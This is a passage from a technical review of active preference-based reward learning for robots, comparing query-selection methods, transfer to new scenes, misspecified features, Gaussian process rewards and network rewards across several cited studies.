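To encourage consistent answers, the 2019 study first asked people to rank the features, which were described in plain language. This probably reduced mistakes, but it also told people which aspects of the movement the robot could learn about. Someone who would otherwise have judged a drive by how smooth it felt may have focused on the listed features instead. The studies may therefore underestimate both how many answers an unprepared person would have to give and how often the features leave out something that matters.

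The ranking itself could have replaced most of the queries. Suppose a person correctly ranks four features by the size of their weights and says whether each is good or bad. If all directions are equally likely beforehand, a new calculation shows that the best estimate from this information alone has an average cosine of 0.97 with the true weights. Knowing only which features are good or bad gives 0.85. The robot in the 2019 study did not use the rankings to set its belief.

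People would find such a ranking hard to give, because the weights depend on the features' units and few people could say whether one standard deviation of speed matters more to them than one standard deviation of distance. But even a rough ranking might save many comparisons. A study could test this by giving the robot the rankings from half the participants at the start.

Participants in other studies got less direct guidance. Those in the 2018 study were told that the goal was safe and efficient driving, which may partly explain why their driving weights were so similar. In Stanford ILIAD's *Highway Questions Experiment*, whose procedure closely matches that of the 2023 highway study, participants first filled in a survey about their driving preferences so that they would know which factors to pay attention to. They were also told that they didn't have to follow conventions such as treating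 the leftmost lane as the fastest. In each of 15 rounds, they trained the car from scratch for 40 seconds.

### Waiting for the next question

Computing time also limits how many questions researchers can ask. Bıyık and Sadigh measured 79 seconds to compose one driving question, so ten questions would mean 13 minutes of waiting, and 150 would mean 3.3 hours. The tosser took 149 seconds per question, so 150 questions would mean more than six hours. Sessions that long would have been impractical, so the 150-query study depended on batches.

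Computing the same 150 driving questions in batches of ten took about 14 minutes. The person would wait about 55 seconds for each batch and could then answer its questions without a pause. For the Fetch arm, composing questions one at a time took so long that the 2024 study did not compare that method with batching.

A method that needs fewer answers can still take longer overall if it spends more time computing each question. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to watch two drives and choose. With the computing times from the 2024 study, 40 composed driving questions would take 37 minutes, while 70 questions chosen in batches from a pool would take 27. The second session is shorter, but the person spends 23 minutes judging drives instead of 13. Which is better depends on whether people find waiting or answering more tiring, and a study could measure this by recording how their accuracy changes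 over a session.

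## Tests of whether the learned reward carries over to new situations

A robot can have a high weight alignment score and still behave badly. The score compares the learned weights with the person's true weights, but the robot's behaviour depends on which available trajectory earns the highest learned reward. Suppose a person cares only about the first of two features, so their true weights are (1, 0). The robot has to choose between trajectory A, with features (1, 0), and trajectory B, with features (0, 4).

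| Weights | Cosine with the true weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.24 | B |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 | −2.40 | A |

The robot picks the wrong trajectory when it uses the estimate with the higher score. That estimate's error in the second weight is only 0.31, but B has a value of 4 on that feature, so the error adds 1.24 to B's estimated reward.

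The scores also depend on the designer's units. If the designer measured the second feature in units four times as large, B's features would be (0, 1), and the two estimates would become (0.95, 1.24) and (0.8, −2.4). The robot would behave as before, but the cosines would drop to 0.61 and 0.32. Rescaling every feature to equal variance under random driving, as *Asking Easy Questions* does, makes the units less arbitrary. This rescaling doesn't help if the trajectories in a particular scene vary much more in one feature than random driving does.

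Whether an error in the estimate matters also depends on which trajectories are available. If B had a value of 3 on the second feature instead of 4, its reward under the first estimate would be 0.93, and the robot would correctly choose A. If the choice were between A and a trajectory with features (0, −4), the robot would choose correctly using the first estimate but not the second.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, add that the alignment score is the same number in every scene, so it cannot show how well a robot copes with a new one. They measure the path error instead, which expresses regret as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, again using the person's true weights:

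path error = (cost of learned path / lowest possible cost) − 1

For the driving task, a drive was planned for each of 3,000 random weight vectors. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few narrow clusters, because many different weight vectors produce nearly the same drive.

There are good reasons to expect a learned reward to transfer to new situations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares it with a learned policy, which specifies an action for each state. A slight change in the environment, such as noisier movements, can make a policy useless, whereas the robot can keep the reward and plan again. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the true reward is linear in the features, a fairly small number of comparisons can in principle determine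 it for all trajectories. But this assumes the weights are learned exactly, and they are still approximate after tens of answers.

### Asking about costly confusions

Volume removal and information gain both try to narrow down the weights, including differences between weights that would not change what the robot does. Wilde and colleagues propose asking about the pair of candidate rewards that would be most costly to confuse. Suppose two candidates w and w′ have best paths P and P′. Wilde and colleagues define regret as a ratio, which for using P when w′ is true is

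r(w, w′) = cost of P under w′ / cost of P′ under w′

If P costs 12 under w′ and the best path costs 10, the regret is 1.2. The robot computes this in both directions, adds the two and multiplies by its current belief in each candidate:

score = b(w) · b(w′) · [r(w, w′) + r(w′, w)]

It then shows the person P and P′ for the highest-scoring pair. The beliefs keep it from asking about a disastrous confusion that earlier answers have already made very unlikely.

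Two candidates with the same best path have a regret of 1 in both directions, so mistaking one for the other does no harm. The printed formula still gives such a pair a positive score, which could become the highest if both candidates were likely. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would prevent this. The problem does not arise in the driving experiments, which use rewards and define regret as 1 minus the ratio, so identical paths have zero regret.

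They compared the rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, with ten queries per run and 200 runs per task. The simulated users made mistakes with probabilities given by the logistic curve. The first task was the usual driving scene. The second added features such as sideways acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, so it had to learn 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time.

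| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | about the same overall | about the same overall | 84% | 94% |
| Driving, more features | median about 0.05 after 10 queries | mean and median near 0 after 8 | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | mean still about 0.15 after 8 queries | near 0 in almost all runs after 5 | 99% | 99% |

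On the four-feature task, information gain learned the weights more accurately than maximum regret, but the resulting drives were no better. Simulated users made fewer mistakes under maximum regret in both driving tasks, because that rule selects trajectories that differ a lot in reward. In these tasks, information gain chose from random trajectories and maximum regret chose from optimal ones. The researchers report that information gain's results did not change when it chose from optimal trajectories too.

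With five queries, the mobile robot learned which path to take on one trip but very little about the 19 weights. It had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each pair of start and goal, and picking one of 32 takes at most five bits. Reaching an alignment of 0.95 with 19 features requires more than 30 bits, and both rules did equally badly at learning the weights.

Computing maximum regret requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. The mobile robot's planner could do this exactly. For driving, the researchers used a general-purpose optimiser that sometimes returned poor drives, so they kept a set of drives computed in advance and substituted one whenever it scored better. Planning for a robot arm would be harder still, as the 2019 user study found with its Fetch arm.

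Even with a perfect planner, finding the pair with the highest regret is difficult. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, links a discrete version of the problem to subset sum, which is NP-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely. The experiments avoid this search. For driving, Wilde draws 200 weight vectors in advance, plans a drive for each and scores all the pairs.

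### Which errors predict behaviour in a new scene

Wilde and colleagues also tested directly whether success in one driving scene predicts success in others. They created five new scenes by changing where the other car started. For each of 40 simulated users, they generated 200 estimates of the weights and measured the path error of each estimate in the original scene and in the new ones.

An estimate's path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with its path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with the error in its weights. With the additional driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. How a robot drives in one scene is therefore a much better predictor of how it will drive in similar scenes than its alignment score is. The new scenes were only mildly different, though, with the same road and the same number of cars.

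Estimates with an alignment score (cosine) of at least 0.98 produced the best drive in every new scene. Reaching 0.98, an angle of about 11.5 degrees, takes about 100 answers for four features by the Cramér–Rao estimate used earlier, compared with 40 for 0.95. A robot that has to work in many scenes may therefore need more than twice as many answers as the usual target requires.

For the mobile robot, neither error predicted anything about trips with other starts and goals. Each of its features measures how far the robot travels through one area, so if none of the paths shown to the user crosses the loading bay, the robot cannot learn from the answers how much the user minds it crossing there. A feature such as speed, by contrast, has a value on every drive, so what the robot learns about it in one scene applies in the next.

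One solution is to ask about several tasks. Wilde's thesis extends an earlier method so that the robot learns about multiple trips at once and chooses which trip to ask about next. In a user study of this method, nearly all participants accepted some of the alternative paths, which let the robot perform its tasks substantially better.

### Learning the reward only up to equivalent behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid the need for a planner. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two rewards behave, and the robot asks the question that should leave the remaining candidates as similar as possible. Ideally, f would compare each candidate with the person's true reward. Since the robot doesn't know that reward, it draws pairs of candidates from its belief and lets one of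 each pair stand in for the truth. The score of a question Q is

score(Q) = Σ over answers q · E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(q)

where E is the average over pairs drawn from the current belief. The score equals the average similarity of two candidates drawn after the answer. The robot can compute it for every question from a single set of weight samples.

As an invented example, suppose a robot has four equally likely candidate rewards, which differ in whether the person minds noise and whether they mind sharp turns. The robot will work in an empty warehouse, where noise makes no difference. It can ask about either noise or turns, and people answer each question correctly 95% of the time. Each question has an information gain of 0.71 bits. Let f be 1 if two candidates agree about sharp turns and 0 otherwise. The question about turns then scores 0.905, and the one about noise scores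 0.5, the same as asking nothing.

Ellis and colleagues use three versions of f:

- The log-likelihood version takes a set of comparisons from the setting where the robot will work. For each comparison, it finds the trajectory that w′ ranks higher and computes the log-probability that a person with weights w would choose it. It adds these up, then does the same with w and w′ swapped.
- The second uses EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. A smaller distance means greater similarity.
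- The ρ-projection version takes a fixed list of trajectories and turns each reward into a list of choice probabilities, exp(reward of the trajectory) divided by the sum of these values over the whole list. Two rewards are similar if their lists of probabilities are close.

Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the robot's new belief in w. Then f no longer depends on w′, and the score is the average log-probability of the weights after the answer, which is the negative entropy of the new belief. The highest-scoring question is therefore the one that reduces entropy most. This score favours certainty about the weights whether or not they affect the robot's behaviour.

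Golovin and Krause's result would guarantee the rule at least 63% of the best adaptive strategy's improvement if the expected similarity were adaptive submodular and never fell as answers came in. Ellis and colleagues do not prove either property for any of their three versions.

The first experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features and a linear reward. In the source setting, where the robot asked its questions, all features followed a bell curve. In the target setting, ten of them were always close to −1 or +1. Over 50 random true rewards, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both learned significantly better than information gain, and each did best on its own measure.

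It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from preparing for the target setting. The features have almost the same mean and variance in both settings, so the change is modest. The new rules also benefited from optimising the measure used to judge them. A run with identical source and target settings could have separated these effects.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions used a Sawyer arm, and the learned reward then had to work for a Jaco arm. The reward was minus the distance between the arm's end and an unknown goal, so it was not linear, but the robot had to learn only the goal's coordinates. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures.

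A third experiment applied a linear reward to text. The system learned a simulated reader's idea of good writing from comments in an online forum about pets' health, and the researchers tested it on comments about philosophy. Both the log-likelihood and ρ-projection rules again did better than information gain. But after enough questions, the log-likelihood rule did better than the ρ-projection rule even on the ρ-projection measure, so matching the rule to the measure doesn't always give the best result.

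Ellis and colleagues plot these results against the number of queries but do not state how many queries each rule needs to reach a given level. They report an improvement of up to 85% over previous methods in learning rewards that transfer well, but do not say which measure or experiment this refers to. The figure is not evidence that a robot could learn with 85% fewer queries. Simulated users gave all the answers in the three experiments.

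### A real arm with the obstacle moved

Palan and colleagues tested transfer with people and a physical robot. Fifteen participants taught a Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each participant used two systems. One used the DemPref method, which had reduced the number of queries needed in simulation, and participants gave it a single demonstration and answered 15 queries. The other learned only from five demonstrations. The researchers varied which system came first.

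For each system, the arm was trained in simulation with the learned reward and then ran three movements on the real robot. The two test scenes both differed from the one used for teaching. Participants thought the arm trained with queries did the task better and would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to use.

The arm trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test scene the block was closer to the robot than before. The penalty for passing near it then exceeded the reward for reaching the goal, so the arm stayed away.

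A teaching scene can hide such an error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that reaching the goal adds 4 times the goal weight to the reward, and that passing the block subtracts the obstacle weight once in the teaching scene and 3 times in the test scene. For an arm with a goal weight of 1 and an obstacle weight of 2, reaching changes the reward by 4 − 2 = 2 in the teaching scene but by 4 − 6 = −2 in the test scene. Five successful demonstrations in the teaching scene are therefore compatible with either reaching or stopping short in the test scene. A query could distinguish these possibilities by asking the person to compare a reach that passes very close to the block with a movement that stops short.

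Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied teaching scenes would fix the system that used only demonstrations. They say preference queries may be more robust to these problems, but leave a rigorous test to future work.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of the queries. The researchers chose five demonstrations and 15 queries so that a simulated agent would learn about equally well from both systems. The match probably did not hold for participants, whose demonstrations were worse than a planner's. Participants judged the arm only in the altered scenes, so the demonstration-only system might have done badly in the original scene too. In that case, poor transfer would not be the only problem.

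### Changing the scene between queries

A robot can also prepare for new scenes by asking about several of them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduces a first version of CRED that changes the scene before each query. Within each scene, CRED plans for several candidate rewards as described earlier, and a statistical model predicts which other scenes might allow a better question. For instance, if every road in a map is paved, no comparison can reveal how much the person dislikes gravel, but the robot can ask about a version of the map with a gravel shortcut.

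Linear rewards were tested on two tasks, in scenes the robot had not used for learning. In one, the robot learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass, then had to cross three other grids. In the other, it learned on an invented network of nine junctions, then planned routes on real street maps, where some distances were about 80 times as long as any in training. Ten simulated users each had different true reward weights.

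CRED's estimates reached the true reward within about 15 queries. The next best method, which applied information gain to random trajectories in the original scene, took about 25 queries and sometimes did not reach it. The table shows the average reward lost in the new scenes at the end of training.

| Method | New grids | Real street maps |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| Information gain over random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
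| CRED without changing the scene | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Changing the scene, but planning only with the average weights | 4.77% | 3.49% |

On the grids, CRED's advantage was statistically significant. The standard deviations were several times larger than the averages, so the typical loss was small but a few were very large. On the street maps, CRED reduced the loss by 97% compared with the next best method, whose loss was only a third of a percent. Changing the scene alone was not enough, as the last row shows.

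Tung and colleagues assume that the robot knows the right features and that the true weights stay the same in every scene. These assumptions make transfer easier, because only errors in the estimated weights can make the learned reward wrong in a new scene.

The 2026 version of CRED tests whether the scenes need to be chosen carefully. Tung and colleagues compared CRED with methods that picked scenes at random, and gave both the same number of scenes to consider. CRED's scenes led to more accurate rewards on three simulated tasks, except that in street navigation, random trajectories in random scenes were competitive. This was partly because those trajectories did not have to reach the goal and could therefore vary more. People found such trajectories harder to judge.

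Among the 25 participants in the user study described earlier, the median correlation between the learned and assigned rewards on the table task was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for random trajectories in random scenes. On the navigation task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57. Only the difference on the navigation task was significant. The researchers computed these correlations over a grid of possible feature values, which is equivalent to taking the cosine between the two weight vectors after multiplying each weight by its feature's range. This corrects for the designer's choice of units, but not for which trajectories are available in a scene. In the example at the start of this section, with feature ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 4, the estimate that picks the wrong trajectory would have a correlation of 0.61, higher than the 0.32 for the estimate that picks the right one.

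The study also ran the learned rewards on physical robots, but only as a demonstration, so it does not show how well rewards learned from real people work in unseen scenes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses a test that would also suit comparisons, although its robot learns the feature itself, from other kinds of feedback. The robot learns to avoid a laptop, which is then moved elsewhere on the table. If the laptop never moved, a robot that had only learned to avoid one corner of the table would pass.

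Researchers could measure transfer for real people without knowing their true weights. Each person would answer training queries in one set of scenes, then test queries in those scenes and in new ones. If the learned reward predicted 85% of the test answers in the familiar scenes and 75% in the new ones, the 10-point gap would directly measure the accuracy lost in transfer, provided the two sets of test queries were equally difficult.

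### New scenes and new users

A new scene gives the robot different trajectories to choose from but leaves the person's weights the same. A new user may have different weights, so even a perfect estimate of the first person's weights can be wrong for the second. Ellis and colleagues use many simulated users, as do the CRED simulations, but the robot learns each user's weights from scratch. These results show that the method works for varied preferences, but they don't show that one user's reward suits another.

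Some recent work carries information from one group of people to another, mostly as features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* tests its learned features on a new population and a new task, but each user still has to rank behaviours so the robot can learn their reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) finds that learning a separate reward for each user is highly unstable when everyone gives only a few noisy labels. It instead learns features from all users' trajectories together, then fits one reward to each cluster of users.

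With designer-chosen features, one can estimate how much less information a robot would need from a new user if it started from the average user's weights. Suppose it knows that the new user's four weights lie within 30 degrees of that average. By the calculation used for the theoretical floor, this provides 5.1 of the 7.2 bits needed for a cosine of 0.95, so the user's answers must provide about two more. This reduction depends on the new user being typical, and two of the ten drivers in Bıyık and Sadigh's study were not. A robot that gave zero probability to weights beyond 30 degrees could never learn the weights of someone outside that range, however many questions that person answered.

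## What happens when the designer's features are wrong or incomplete

A linear reward can only express preferences about the features the designer chose. If a person cares about something else, there may be no weights that reproduce their preferences, in which case the reward is misspecified. The robot can still ask questions, update its belief and settle on an estimate, but this process gives no sign that the estimate is wrong.

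### A rider who dislikes jerky steering

The passing example has two features, progress and the gap to the other car, and three candidates: hurried, balanced and cautious. Suppose the rider is hurried but also hates jerky steering, so their true reward is progress minus jerk, but neither feature measures jerk.

In trajectory A the car swerves out and passes quickly, while in trajectory B it stays behind. A has 2 more units of progress and 3 more units of jerk, so the true reward difference is 2 − 3 = −1 and the rider picks B 73% of the time. A cautious rider who cares only about the gap would also have a reward difference of −1, so the robot can't distinguish the two riders by their answers to this question.

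Suppose the robot asks several questions with these same feature differences, and the rider picks the slow drive about as often as expected.

| Answers so far | Hurried | Balanced | Cautious | Entropy of the belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 10, of which 7 for B | under 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 20, of which 14 for B | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

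The robot ends up 97% sure that the rider doesn't care about progress at all. If it later drives on a wide road where it could pass smoothly, it will stay behind, even though the rider would choose the fast drive there 88% of the time.

The mistake arises because every fast drive in these questions was also jerky. If half the fast drives had been smooth, the rider would have picked the slow drive 73% of the time when the fast one was jerky and 12% of the time when it was smooth, or 43% overall. The balanced candidate predicts 40%, and after 20 typical answers it would hold about 98% of the probability. The robot would therefore reach a different conclusion about the same rider, again with great confidence, because it asked different questions. With many answers, the robot's belief settles on the weights that best predict the answers to the questions it happened to ask.

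### Why a narrow belief is no reassurance

Under the logistic curve, one can work out how much each answer sharpens the belief. The logarithm of the belief becomes more sharply curved by

p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ

where p is the predicted probability of choosing A and ψψᵀ is the grid of products of the feature differences. This expression depends on the question and on the candidate weights, but not on which answer the person gave. The belief therefore narrows whether or not the answers make sense. Even coin tosses would narrow it, around w = 0, which stands for a person with no preference about any of the features.

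The stopping rule has the same weakness because it relies on information gain, which the robot calculates from its own belief and model of the answers. Once the remaining candidates all predict similar answers, the gain is small and the robot stops, even if they are all wrong.

A short weight vector w is a weak sign that the features are missing something the rider cares about. Preferences that no feature captures look like random errors, and the robot accounts for them by making w shorter. In the mixed pool, the weights that best fit the answers give a reward difference of only 0.30 in favour of the fast drive, whereas a hurried rider with no dislike of jerk would have a difference of 2. But a rider who wasn't paying attention could also produce a w this short.

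### What would reveal the error

A better check is how well the learned reward predicts held-out comparisons. In the mixed pool, every question has the same feature differences, so any given set of weights predicts the same answer to every question and is right at most 57% of the time. A reward that also included jerk as a feature would be right 81% of the time.

An accuracy of 57% alone could still mean that the rider is erratic, but repeating questions would show whether they are. The rider in the example would repeat their own answer 70% of the time, compared with 51% for an erratic rider whose choices depended only on the two features. If people repeat their answers much more often than the model predicts, something they care about is missing from the features.

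The held-out questions also have to include drives in which the missing feature varies independently of the others. In the first pool, where every fast drive was jerky, the cautious candidate predicts the rider's choices as well as any model could, so more questions from that pool wouldn't show that a feature is missing. The robot's own plans are a better source of test questions. If the robot shows the rider its planned slow drive alongside a smooth fast one, the rider will usually reject the plan.

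### Learning an extra feature

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* had found similar weights for most drivers. One possible reason is that its features could not express how drivers differ. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* tests this idea by adding a feature that a neural network learns from each person's answers. The reward remains a weighted sum:

r = (weights × four hand-coded features) + (weight × learned feature)

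The hand-coded features cover lane position, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. At each time step, it receives the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights together to make the person's choices more probable.

The researchers trained on 70 of each person's 100 actively chosen comparisons and used the other 30 to pick the best five networks out of 40 training runs. They then tested both rewards on the 75 standard comparisons. The extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

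The smallest of these gains amounts to one or two test questions and could be chance for any single driver, but 14 improvements out of 15 are hard to explain by chance. Some of the improvement may have come from readjusting the original weights rather than from the new feature. The test questions also came from planning drives for random weights on the hand-coded features, so they may have contained few deliberate contrasts in anything those features leave out. The test could therefore understate what was missing.

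With only the hand-coded features, the best planned drives were almost identical for nearly all participants. Once the reward included the learned feature, the drives varied from person to person while staying on the road and avoiding collisions, except for the driver whose accuracy had not improved.

The designer's choices still limit what such a network can learn. For one driver, the learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car, but it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the network learned that this driver preferred to be in front. The network also could not measure jerky steering directly, because it received only one time step at a time and jerk depends on how the steering changes between steps.

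The researchers also changed how they chose questions, planning the best drive for each of two likely but different weight vectors so that both options looked realistic. Choosing questions by information gain had produced one in which the car either crashed repeatedly into its neighbour or left the road and reversed. A driver's answer to such a question gives some information about the hand-coded features but little about the driver's personal style. The robot still chose all the questions using the hand-coded features, and the network learned its feature only afterwards.

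### Letting the reward curve

A designer can also list the right quantities but combine them wrongly. A weighted sum rewards either more or less of a feature, so it can't represent a preference for a moderate amount. The designer can fix this by adding a new feature, such as the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, but only if they know in advance which amount is best.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, the kind of flexible model that Park and Collins's robot used. It assumes only that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Apart from a correction that sets the reward of one reference trajectory to zero, the correlation between two rewards is

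exp(−θ · distance²)

where the distance is measured between the two feature lists and θ is a setting. With θ = 1, trajectories 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and trajectories 2 apart have a correlation of 0.02. An answer therefore changes the estimated rewards of the two trajectories shown and of others like them, and has almost no effect on distant ones.

In the user study, ten people taught a Fetch arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also its two features, and it did not know where the targets were. A linear reward can only rise or fall steadily as shots get harder or go further to one side, so its best shot always lies near a corner of the range and can't be one aimed at a target in the middle.

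Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions.

| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

The first method did significantly better than each of the others on both measures. The accuracies were measured on only 50 test answers in total. With random questions, the flexible reward predicted no better than the linear one, so both the shape of the reward and the choice of questions mattered.

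Fifteen answers were enough here partly because the task only required picking the best of eight targets, which takes three bits. Ranking all eight would take 15.3 bits, more than 15 answers can provide. The task also suited the Gaussian process, since most of the targets lay where a linear reward cannot have its maximum.

The researchers compared the two kinds of reward more evenly in simulations of driving and capsule throwing, with up to 200 questions. When the simulated user's reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's results varied widely depending on how well a straight line fit. These results agree with Park and Collins's, in which a linear model stopped improving on users with curved rewards. The Gaussian process also worked without the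 fine-tuning of feature formulas that earlier studies had done for linear rewards.

This flexibility requires many more comparisons as features are added. Unlike a linear model, a Gaussian process has to learn about each region of feature space from nearby answers. If each feature's range divides into five distinct regions, two features give 25 combinations and four give 625. The method therefore still needs a designer to reduce each trajectory to a few numbers.

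Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, extend the method to cases where the robot only has to find the best trajectory in one fixed scene, so it can ignore differences between bad trajectories. In their simulations, a version designed for this goal came closest to the best trajectory when the robot had very few answers. The original version took much longer to compute and did better, if at all, only after many questions.

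### Too many features, wrong answers and missing information

To avoid missing features, a designer might give the robot every available measurement and use the answers to learn which ones matter. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. A program compared the trajectories without error, using each task's true reward.

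In a first test, robots were trained with linear rewards learned from 2,000 comparisons over a few well-chosen features. For feeding, the features were the distance to the mouth, the number of food pieces in the mouth and the number on the floor. The robots succeeded 99.7% of the time at feeding and 90.7% at scratching. A robot arm reaching for a target did worse, probably because its learned reward used only the distance to the target, while the true reward also penalised large movements.

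They then added raw measurements, such as joint angles and head position, to the same linear rewards. Performance fell as the number of measurements grew, even though the useful features were still there. In the feeding task, the reward gave a large weight to the force of the spoon on the person. Successful feeding always involves some contact with the mouth, and most failures involved none, so force predicted success well in the training data. A robot trained to maximise this reward pushed the spoon against the person's head. In the scratching task, the robot pressed its tool against its own base.

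Here, an irrelevant measurement was correlated with success, so it received weight it should not have had. This is the reverse of the jerky-steering problem, in which an unmeasured quantity was correlated with a feature and distorted that feature's weight.

Neural networks had the same problem, even with much more data. In a later version of the study, Tien and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The inputs included everything the true reward depended on, along with some distractors.

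| Task and reward model | Comparisons | Held-out answers predicted | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, linear, three chosen features | 2,000 | not given | 99.7% |
| Feeding, network | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% |
| Feeding, network | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% |
| Feeding, network | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% |
| Scratching, linear, two chosen features | 2,000 | not given | 90.7% |
| Scratching, network | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% |

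The comparison between the linear and network rows isn't strictly controlled, because the researchers used only pairs at least 60 places apart in a ranking of 120 trajectories for the linear rewards, and the training procedures also differed. But the networks' low success rates show that high held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee that a robot trained on the reward will succeed. The scratching reward predicted 93% of the held-out answers, yet the robot trained with it almost never scratched the itch. The held-out trajectories came from the same mixture of skilled and random movements as the training data, while the trained robot moved in ways that neither set contained. In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the failing robot's behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward, a mistake that a person shown both would have noticed at once.

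Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons that involved the robot's latest behaviour, retraining the reward and the robot 50 times, but the problem remained. They compared all the available pairs instead of choosing informative ones, so the result doesn't show whether active questions would help. They suggest testing this for questions that a robot composes from scratch, as Sadigh's robot does.

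The later experiments, which all used networks, varied three other conditions:

- Removing distractors generally helped. Feeding was an exception, because there the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.
- When about 3% of the answers were wrong, performance dropped, and distractors made the drop worse. Adding more comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to make matters worse still.
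- For partial observation, they hid the food counts in the feeding task. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

The experiment with wrong answers also showed a weakness in comparing rewards directly, because the result depended on which trajectories were used. Tien and colleagues used the EPIC distance to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one. On the training trajectories, the reward learned from partly wrong answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct answers (0.136 against 0.165). On the trajectories the robot produced while practising, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

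These results do not apply directly to a robot that asks 20 questions about four features. Tien and colleagues fitted a single best reward instead of keeping a belief over possible rewards, and reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behaviour much more extensively than a planner that picks from a few hundred drives. But their linear models also failed, so using a linear reward does not protect against a badly chosen list of features.

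### What it costs to drop the linear assumption

Neural networks can learn features directly from raw measurements, but they have thousands of parameters or more. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used hundreds to thousands of comparisons to train network rewards for simulated robots and Atari games. Bıyık and colleagues say that tens of thousands are typically needed. Tien and colleagues mention earlier work that needed far fewer, learning Atari games and simulated running from at most 24 ranked trajectories, equivalent to 276 comparisons.

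The September 2026 paper *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* brings the number down to 68. Its method, PreferenceEKF, works in four steps:

1. The network trains on eight warm-up comparisons, and the computer records how its parameters change along the way.
2. From these changes, the computer extracts 200 directions in which the parameters moved most.
3. The robot keeps a bell-shaped belief over positions along those 200 directions, instead of over every parameter.
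4. After each of 60 further answers, an extended Kalman filter updates this belief. The filter treats the network's predictions as roughly linear near its current estimate, which makes the update quick to compute.

Because its belief has only 200 dimensions, the robot can sample networks from it and use them to calculate information gain, just as it does with weight vectors for a linear reward.

The researchers tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including running, moving through mazes and twirling a pen. The simulated users gave the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other methods of learning network rewards. In one set of tests, its average log-likelihood was about −0.25, so it typically gave the user's answer a probability of 78%. A coin toss would give −0.69.

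Active questions did not do significantly better than random ones for this method (p = 0.077), so most of the saving seems to come from the way the network learns. With real labels from many people, no method predicted well, and active questions gave no advantage. The researchers suggest that the annotators disagreed, which a belief with a single peak can't represent.

A count of 68 looks similar to the counts for linear rewards, but it refers to a different kind of success.

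| Study | Reward model | Comparisons | Who answered | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* | four designed features and one learned by a network | 100 | 15 drivers | predicting each driver's other answers |
| *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* | Gaussian process, two features | 15 | 10 people | predicted answers and the rating of one shot |
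| Tien and colleagues | linear, one to three chosen features | 2,000 | error-free program | performing the task |
| Tien and colleagues | network | 780 to 52,326 | mostly error-free program | performing the task |
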